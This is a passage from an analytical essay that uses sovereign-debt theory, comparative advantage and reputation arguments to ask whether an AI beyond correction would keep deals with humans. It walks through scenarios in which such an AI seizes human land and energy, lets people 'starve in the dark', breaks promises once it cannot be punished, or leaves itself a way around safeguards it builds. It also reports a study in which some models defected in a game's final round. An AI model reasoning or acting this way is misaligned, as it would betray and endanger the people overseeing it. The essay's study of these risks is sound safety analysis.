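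Salib illustrates such restraint with the United States and Guatemala. He says no serious military obstacle prevents the United States from seizing Guatemala's natural resources, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead because war is costly and trade can continue indefinitely. Buying the coffee makes sense as long as running the farms by force would cost more. An AI with cheap and capable robots might find it easier to run the farms itself.

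### What could humans still sell?

Humans could sell their land, metals and other resources, but this trade would end once the AI had bought what it wanted. Salib and Goldstein therefore think that lasting peace depends on the value of human labour. People might stay better than AIs at some work for a long time, perhaps because human hands are more sensitive than robotic ones or because training data is hard to get. But Salib and Goldstein think AIs will probably eventually do every valuable task more efficiently than people.

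Trade might continue even then, because of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others by doing it. Salib and Goldstein imagine Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but she would give up $500 of legal work by doing the return herself, so she hires Betty.

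In the same way, an AI that wanted to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its computers. It could do the work better than they could, but any computing power it spent on controlling repair robots could not go toward finding primes. The more valuable its other work became, the more it could gain by leaving repairs to humans. Thompson uses the same argument to explain why a superintelligence would want any human output.

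An AI, unlike Alice, can copy itself. If Alice could hire a copy of herself for $100 an hour, the copy would do her tax return for $50, and Betty could charge no more than that. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* cites a 2025 model by Restrepo in which wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a worker's skills. As that cost falls, the most an AI would pay a human falls too.

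Comparative advantage can therefore guarantee that people have work, but not that the work pays enough to live on. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* argues that humans will keep gaining from trade, because they and AIs are far from perfect substitutes and can specialise. But it concedes that this work might not pay enough to buy food. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* likewise separates the question of which tasks people should do from how people who own no capital would survive.

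Filan added that dealing with humans might take too much effort. An AI might have to explain which parts of a delicate machine a cleaner may touch, and with which brush. If explaining takes more effort than cleaning, the AI will do the job itself. Salib agreed that this could prevent trade, and that a large surplus of workers could push wages almost to zero. He said economists need to learn much more about when either would happen.

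Low wages would hurt people even if the AI obeyed the law, and an AI beyond correction could also choose not to pay. *Comparative Advantage and AI* includes the objection that the standard theorem shows only that both sides can do at least as well by trading as by having no contact. The theorem doesn't rule out the stronger side doing better still by killing the weaker one and taking its property. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* similarly argues that the theory predicts mutual gains only under conditions that probably do not hold between humans and a superintelligence.

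This objection seems right, and it is a serious problem for Salib and Goldstein, who rely partly on the economist Noah Smith's argument that comparative advantage could preserve well-paid human work. Smith was writing about jobs, and whether people can find work when property rights are secure is a different question from whether an AI would respect those rights. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, also argues that the simplifying assumptions behind comparative advantage break down in a world of powerful AI.

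History gives little reassurance that an AI would keep dealing with humans for the sake of trade. In the discussion of *Comparative Advantage and AI*, one participant claims that Europeans traded little with Native Americans, and another calls this "wildly mistaken". If the second is right, the example is more worrying, because the colonists took most of the land despite trading extensively.

### What do humans cost in land and energy?

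An AI that could seize everything would compare what humans produce for it with what it could produce from the resources they use. Even useful people may not be worth keeping if machines could produce more with the land or energy those people use.

Salib and Goldstein argue that the answer depends on which resource limits the AI. If it is short of chips, it can gain by hiring people, because they don't need advanced chips to live. It can pay them in energy or medicines, which it can easily provide. But if it is short of energy, humans compete with it for what it needs most. Since it can do their work with less energy than they can, it would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

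They suggest that greater power might make the AI less dangerous in this respect. An AI short of energy could build fusion reactors, after which chips might become the limit. But it could then build more chip factories, which need land and energy, and the new chips would need more energy to run. A shortage of chips alone might not protect people for long, because the AI would have a reason to expand whichever input was scarce.

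Numbers from Thompson's model show how better machines could change the AI's choice. Suppose humans use 100 units of energy a year and the AI's share of their output is worth 4. If the AI's machines could produce 0.01 from each unit of energy, seizing that energy would give it 1 a year, and a patient AI would leave people in place. If better machines could produce 0.04 from each unit, the AI would get 4 a year without any humans. It would then have lost its reason to keep them, even if they worked as hard and as well as before.

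### An AI that can supply itself

Humans cannot deter an AI by withholding goods that it can make for itself. Self-supply would therefore protect an AI much as deposits abroad protect a defaulting state, though neither Thompson nor Salib and Goldstein make this comparison with sovereign debt.

In both cases, the party that breaks the agreement can also use what it gains from the breach to replace what its partner provided. The state in Bulow and Rogoff's model makes its first deposit with the money it withholds from its lenders. An AI could build its own supply chain from the factories and power stations it seized. It would also be more secure than the state, which has to rely on foreign banks to return its deposits.

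But a state can open a deposit quickly, while an AI might need years to replace human industry. Until then it would have a reason to keep people productive. In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.95, suppose that after five years machines could give the AI 4 a year without humans. If it takes its share for five years and then seizes everything, its gains up to that point are worth about 26. If it seizes everything at the start, its gains over the same period are worth about 17. It would therefore wait, unless an early seizure let it build the machines much sooner.

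So an AI that depended on people only temporarily could treat them well for several years, then stop as soon as it no longer needed them. Humans who foresaw this would have reason to refuse to help build the machines, or to fight while they still had a chance.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that humans can neither punish nor leave. If machines can replace human output cheaply enough, even a perfectly patient AI would lose nothing by seizing everything, so the AI need not be impatient for the worst outcome to occur.

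He does briefly consider a self-sufficient AI that has no interest in human resources but might harm people as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that humans could bribe it to do less harm, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. But however willing they were to pay, humans could offer only what they own or can do, and this AI needs neither.

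Replacing humans might also be risky for the AI. Thompson mentions the economist Joshua Gans's argument that a paperclip-making AI might not seize all resources, because it could not control the other AIs it would need to do so. An AI that replaced human workers with other AIs could have the same problem. Those AIs might turn against it, so it might prefer to keep dealing with people, who are less capable but also less dangerous. Thompson sets this possibility aside by assuming that his superintelligence is strong enough to control any AI that works for it.

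## Would an AI beyond correction keep its word to protect its reputation?

Suppose an AI is still weak enough for humans to shut down, and humans agree to let it grow into a superintelligence. In return, it promises to spend a large share of the universe's resources on a future that humans would think wonderful. Of the possible bargains between humans and AIs, this one is most like a sovereign loan, because humans give up their power at the start and the AI has to keep its promise later, when nobody can enforce it.

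Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) discuss it in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They advise humans to refuse. They assume the AI does not care what humans want, and argue that it would probably not value promises for their own sake and would have no practical reason to keep this one.

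### A promise that falls due too late

A superintelligence would lack the practical reason to keep its word, because it would have nothing to fear from the people it had cheated. In the general test for keeping an agreement, it would then lose nothing later by a breach, so it would break even a promise that took very little to keep. In Eaton and Gersovitz's model, a country that will never need another loan stops paying for the same reason.

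Yudkowsky and Soares compare this moment to the last round of a repeated game, when nobody can punish cheating later. People are seldom sure that they will never meet again, but sometimes one side becomes so strong that the other clearly can't punish it. European powers broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. In the eighteenth century, the British East India Company offered to help Mir Jafar, a military commander, become ruler of Bengal, and soon afterwards the company effectively ruled Bengal itself. Yudkowsky and Soares add that other rulers generously rewarded foreign supporters, so those who can safely betray their allies don't always do so.

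Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to explain why people sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them. A good reputation helped our ancestors only in the long run, and natural selection could more easily produce a general distaste for cheating than an instinct that weighed each case. They doubt that training would happen to give an AI the same distaste. Even if developers trained an AI to keep deals, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligent version would satisfy that preference in some strange way that did not help humans.

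They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. But they think a weak AI may be unable to bind the stronger one it becomes, much as most adults do not feel bound by promises they made at four. States do repay debts that earlier governments took on, but a new government has its own reasons to pay, because lenders and investors will hold a default against it. A superintelligence would also need its own reason to keep the deals its weaker predecessor made.

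The claim about honour is more speculative than the claim about incentives because it is a prediction about how training will shape minds that nobody has built. If it is wrong, an AI might keep its word even with nothing to gain, but humans would still have to know that in advance.

### Telling a keeper from a breaker

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a laboratory and its AI that badly want a deal because both know a reckless developer is two months away from building another superintelligence, which would destroy them. Even if the AI could make a binding commitment, the humans could not tell whether it had done so, or whether it was lying or mistaken about what it would later choose. The AI could offer them tools for inspecting its reasoning, but they could not check that the tools worked. It could also help build safeguards, but an AI clever enough to design good ones could leave itself a way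 around them.

They compare humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 to them if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer should pay only if the chance that the car works is at least 80%. But a salesman may sell working cars to mechanics and broken ones to people who can't tell the difference. An AI might likewise keep its deals only with those who can tell whether it intends to, which humans can't do.

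Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss sovereign debt, but the ways lenders usually deal with doubtful borrowers would not help much with an AI. Lenders charge a risky state more, but asking an AI for more would not help, because one that did not intend to keep its word would promise any share of the universe. In Amador and Phelan's model, lenders also learn from each year without a default, but only because an opportunistic government might well have defaulted. A weak AI has reason to keep its small promises whether or not it means to keep the large one. If humans start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the AI is honest, and an honest AI and a dishonest one would both keep every small promise, then the chance is still 50% after a hundred kept promises.

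Agents that can read each other's reasoning could do better. Yudkowsky and Soares describe work that MIRI published in 2014 on a prisoner's dilemma between computer programs that play once and can read each other's code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. MIRI's researchers proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even if their code differs.

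This looks circular, since each FairBot is waiting for a proof about the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem removes the difficulty. It states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. The argument for two FairBots runs as follows:

1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate", and suppose that it has a proof.
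2. Each FairBot would find the proof, learn that the other will cooperate, and cooperate too. So if the statement has a proof, it is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof. Both FairBots find it and cooperate.

FairBot cannot be cheated, because it cooperates with a program only after proving that the program will cooperate. A related program, PrudentBot, also cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it, but defects against some that would cooperate whatever it did. Humans who let an AI grow powerful without being able to read its mind would be like the programs that PrudentBot defects against.

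Yudkowsky and Soares use proof as a stand-in for other kinds of reasoning and do not expect real AIs to run on proofs. They think two superintelligences could verify each other well enough to make deals, but that humans could not take part.

### Would robbing humans frighten other AIs?

An AI that humans cannot punish may still care what other AIs think of it. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi imagines an economy of many different AIs that earn wages, own property and make contracts. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, he does not assume that human labour stays useful. People could live on income from land and shares instead. He argues that AIs would leave this property alone because seizing it would make everyone's property less secure.

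His example is Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution to take it, and they could easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because people elsewhere would fear being next and stop working and investing. He points to Russia after the revolution, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. In episode 48 of Filan's podcast AXRP, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation probably caused only part of these declines.

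Fear of losing its own property could lead an AI to leave humans alone. Suppose its share of human property would be worth 5 and its own property is worth 60. It does better not to seize human property if doing so would raise its chance of losing everything by more than about eight percentage points.

Filan objected that the increase might be close to zero. Property rights are useful because they let productive people and AIs plan and invest. If humans no longer produced anything, AIs could rob them and still respect the property rights of everyone who was productive. A productive AI would then have no reason to think it would be robbed next.

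Assadi replied that an AI would not always be working, because newer AIs would make each generation obsolete. An obsolete AI that still owned its savings would be in the same position as the humans, so it would be unwise for it to help establish a rule that the useless can be robbed. An AI that planned to retire would have the same worry. He suggested that if AIs could avoid obsolescence through upgrades, perhaps humans could too, though Filan expected AIs to be easier to upgrade.

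Filan then asked about AIs so capable that they never expect to become obsolete. Suppose they do 60% of the work and weaker AIs do the rest. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might respond to a seizure with a kind of general strike, or at least demand higher wages, and the strongest could then lose more than they gained. Filan pointed out that the strongest could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first. Small AIs might also remain the cheapest way to do simple work, in which case the strongest would just have to rebuild them.

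The prospect of becoming obsolete gives an AI a good reason to oppose a rule against the useless, but a weaker reason to oppose a rule against humans. Since an AI cannot become human, it might feel safe under a rule that protected every AI. Assadi doubts that AIs would divide the world into humans and AIs. He expects mixed groups of both to compete with each other, and thinks that humans would make the division more likely by denying AIs rights. He also recalls the German pastor Martin Niemöller, who accepted discrimination against Jews until the Nazis extended it to members of his own congregation. Whether AIs would fear something similar depends on how much they trusted one another to stop at humans.

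Filan applied the argument to how people treat animals. If fear of setting a bad example were a strong motive, people might stop killing pigs in case AIs later treated humans the same way, but most people have not. Assadi replied that most people have never considered that AIs might one day judge them, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. He also thought the comparison was weak because animals cannot make agreements and do not respect each other's lives or property.

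The American government's treatment of the Cherokees is a closer case, because the two sides had treaties. President Andrew Jackson's administration broke them and took the Cherokees' land. Assadi writes that other tribes then had much less reason to take American offers seriously, which worsened later wars. He thinks the policy was a mistake, caused by racism and the government's inability to keep settlers out. Yudkowsky and Soares say that any damage European powers expected to their reputation was too small to stop them from driving tribes off their land. Both accounts can be right, because the harm a betrayal does to a reputation deters only an actor that expects it and cares enough about it.

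One reckless AI could also start a general breakdown. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of seizing something, and that once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. If 200 AIs act independently, the chance that at least one seizes something is about 63%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought AIs might police each other to protect the system.

### Can reputation work without law?

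These arguments rely on AIs keeping agreements that no court enforces. In his interview with Salib, Filan argued that people already often keep such agreements. Someone had stolen his phone in Britain, and pursuing the matter would have cost more than the phone was worth. If an airline took his money and gave him no flight, he could tell everyone online. Companies can also warn each other about bad customers, as they do through credit ratings. He thought reputation might work fairly well for small, repeated trades between humans and AIs.

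Salib agreed that the economy would work much worse without reputation, but said that reputation builds on law. He asked Filan to imagine Apple with no legal rights. It could not enforce a large contract, recover money taken by whoever had the passwords to its accounts, or complain if someone threatened to burn down its headquarters unless it handed over 10,000 iPhones. He mentioned *Order Without Law*, a book by the law professor Robert Ellickson about communities that manage without courts. Such communities tend to be small and close-knit, and their members repeatedly make small trades with each other. Strangers find it harder to make large commitments without a court to enforce them.

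Filan guessed that his own informal arrangements work about 80% of the time and accepted that a large company needs a higher rate. If a project depends on ten separate promises, each with an 80% chance of being kept, there is only about an 11% chance that all ten will be kept.

Sovereign lending is an exception to Salib's pattern, because the sums are huge and courts can collect little. But states and their main lenders are few and know each other well, and courts can still obstruct a defaulter's payments. An AI beyond correction would face no court. Its reputation could restrain it best if it dealt repeatedly with a small number of partners who quickly heard about any breach.

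### What would a betrayer lose?

None of these writers applies the theory of sovereign debt to an AI's promises, but the theory helps to show when a bad reputation would do an AI little harm and when it would do a lot. Suppose an AI beyond correction has promised humans energy worth 10 a year and buys chips and metals worth 100 a year from other AIs.

If the AI breaks its promise, the sellers may stop giving it credit, but it can still buy from them by paying in advance, as Bulow and Rogoff's defaulter does for insurance. Paying three months earlier at 5% interest costs it about 1.25 a year, while the breach saves it 10. Fear of losing credit would therefore make the AI keep its promise only if doing so cost about 1.25 a year or less.

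The AI loses more if the breach lowers everyone's trust in it. Suppose it also earns 12 a year from joint projects in which its partners commit resources long before it has to do its part. Advance payment would not convince them that their investment was safe. If all these partners leave after the breach, the AI loses 13.25 a year from the following year on, so it keeps its promise to humans if its discount factor is at least about 0.76.

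As with Cole and Kehoe's oil companies, reputation restrains the AI only if its partners take one breach as a sign of others. They might instead decide that the AI cheats only those it does not fear. In Tomz's theory, a reputation changes only when an actor does something unexpected, so partners who had always expected the AI to abandon humans would learn nothing new when it did. And if AIs could read each other's reasoning, as FairBot does, they would have little need to judge a partner by how it had treated humans. Assadi doubts that they could, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Two AIs might jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but he notes that either could hide a flaw in it. If he is right that AIs would struggle to verify each other, his case for human safety is stronger, because AIs that could do so well would have less need of a reputation that also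 protected humans.

A betrayer might also find that nobody will deal honestly with it. In Kletzer and Wright's model, a defaulter has this problem with foreign banks, an assumption that is more plausible for AIs that no court controls than for modern banks. If every seller took the betrayer's advance payments without delivering, the betrayer would lose all its trade, and fear of that could make an AI keep a much larger promise. But an AI that could make its own chips would escape this punishment.

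An AI would suffer these losses only if someone else's opinion mattered to it. If one AI dominated and could supply itself, no other AI would be left to refuse it credit or draw a lesson from what it did. Assadi accepts that property rights would not protect humans in that case. He puts the chance that AI software improves itself explosively, which could produce such an AI, at 5% to 10%. When Filan asked how likely human extinction or enslavement would be if people followed Assadi's advice, Assadi guessed 5% to 10%, and perhaps twice that if they did not. These figures are personal guesses, and Yudkowsky and Soares would put the danger far higher.

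### Promises that humans make to AIs

Humans have the opposite problem when they want an AI to trust them. A laboratory might promise to reward a misaligned AI later if it behaves safely and does useful work now. The AI is not a legal person and could not sue, so the laboratory would be in the same position as a sovereign debtor.

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) and the discussion that followed considered several ways to make such commitments credible. Lawmakers could let AIs make contracts themselves, as Salib and Goldstein suggest. A foundation could make contracts for them, with trustees bound as far as possible to serve their interests. Or individuals the AI trusted could promise to carry out the deal. Nardo came to think that the credibility would come mostly from such people's habit of keeping promises, and little from the legal arrangements.

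The AI would also have to believe the deal was real. Mikhail Samin objected that a laboratory could fake everything the AI saw. Nardo replied that this is harder if the AI can move freely around the internet, since a convincing fake video call takes more work than a fake email. But that freedom also makes the AI harder to monitor. Another participant argued that humans should not pay until they can reliably detect and stop dangerous AIs, so the AI would have to wait a long time for its reward. Nardo suggested that small harmless payments, such as a $100 donation to charity at an AI's request, could set a precedent in the meantime.

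Stephen Fowler worried that an AI could exploit people who felt obliged to it. Nardo limited the proposal to AIs that could not simply take what they wanted, since an AI strong enough to do so would have little use for a reward.

Reputation may work better for promises that humans make to AIs. A laboratory expects to make offers to many later AIs, and those AIs may learn from their training data whether it kept its earlier promises. It therefore has future deals to lose, unlike a superintelligence making its last deal with humans. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should keep promises to AIs on moral grounds anyway. They object even to offering ChatGPT $2,000 for a better answer with no intention of paying.

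### How do language models respond to reputation?

Experiments can at least show whether current AIs take reputations into account. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had language models play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma presented as an investment game. Each player got 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the other player got 2.

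The researchers told each model that its partner was a person from an online pool, but the partner actually followed a script. The script was either generous, rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection, or extortionate, cooperating just enough to keep the other player interested. Before the game, the researchers told the model either that a questionnaire had shown its partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about its partner. After each round, the model saw a picture of the partner's face, which in some games showed emotion.

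In a first study of older models, a partner's reputation, conduct and facial expressions all affected cooperation. De Melo and colleagues then tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which can reason at length before they answer, in 180 games each. These models cooperated in 61.9% of rounds with partners who had a good reputation and 41.5% with those who had a bad one. The partner's conduct mattered much more. The models cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. Facial expressions had no clear overall effect.

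In another game, cooperating was the player's best choice whatever the partner did. The newer models always cooperated, but the older ones did so only about 60% of the time, which suggests that the older models partly imitated familiar patterns without understanding the payoffs.

The last round is the most relevant to a promise that falls due when the partner can no longer retaliate. With a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and sometimes if the partner had a bad one. So capable models do not all cheat when cheating becomes safe. This counts against any claim that reasoning ability alone makes an AI betray its partners, though Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals.

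But the researchers varied only the partner's reputation, not the model's. The game was anonymous, so defecting could not damage a model's reputation with anyone else. The points had no real value to the model, and the scripted partners could not adapt to what it did. None of the models had promised anything, and their developers could still retrain them. A closer test would have a model make a promise, let it break that promise safely, and vary who would find out. Even then, a model might behave well because it suspected a test, a motive that an AI beyond correction would not have.
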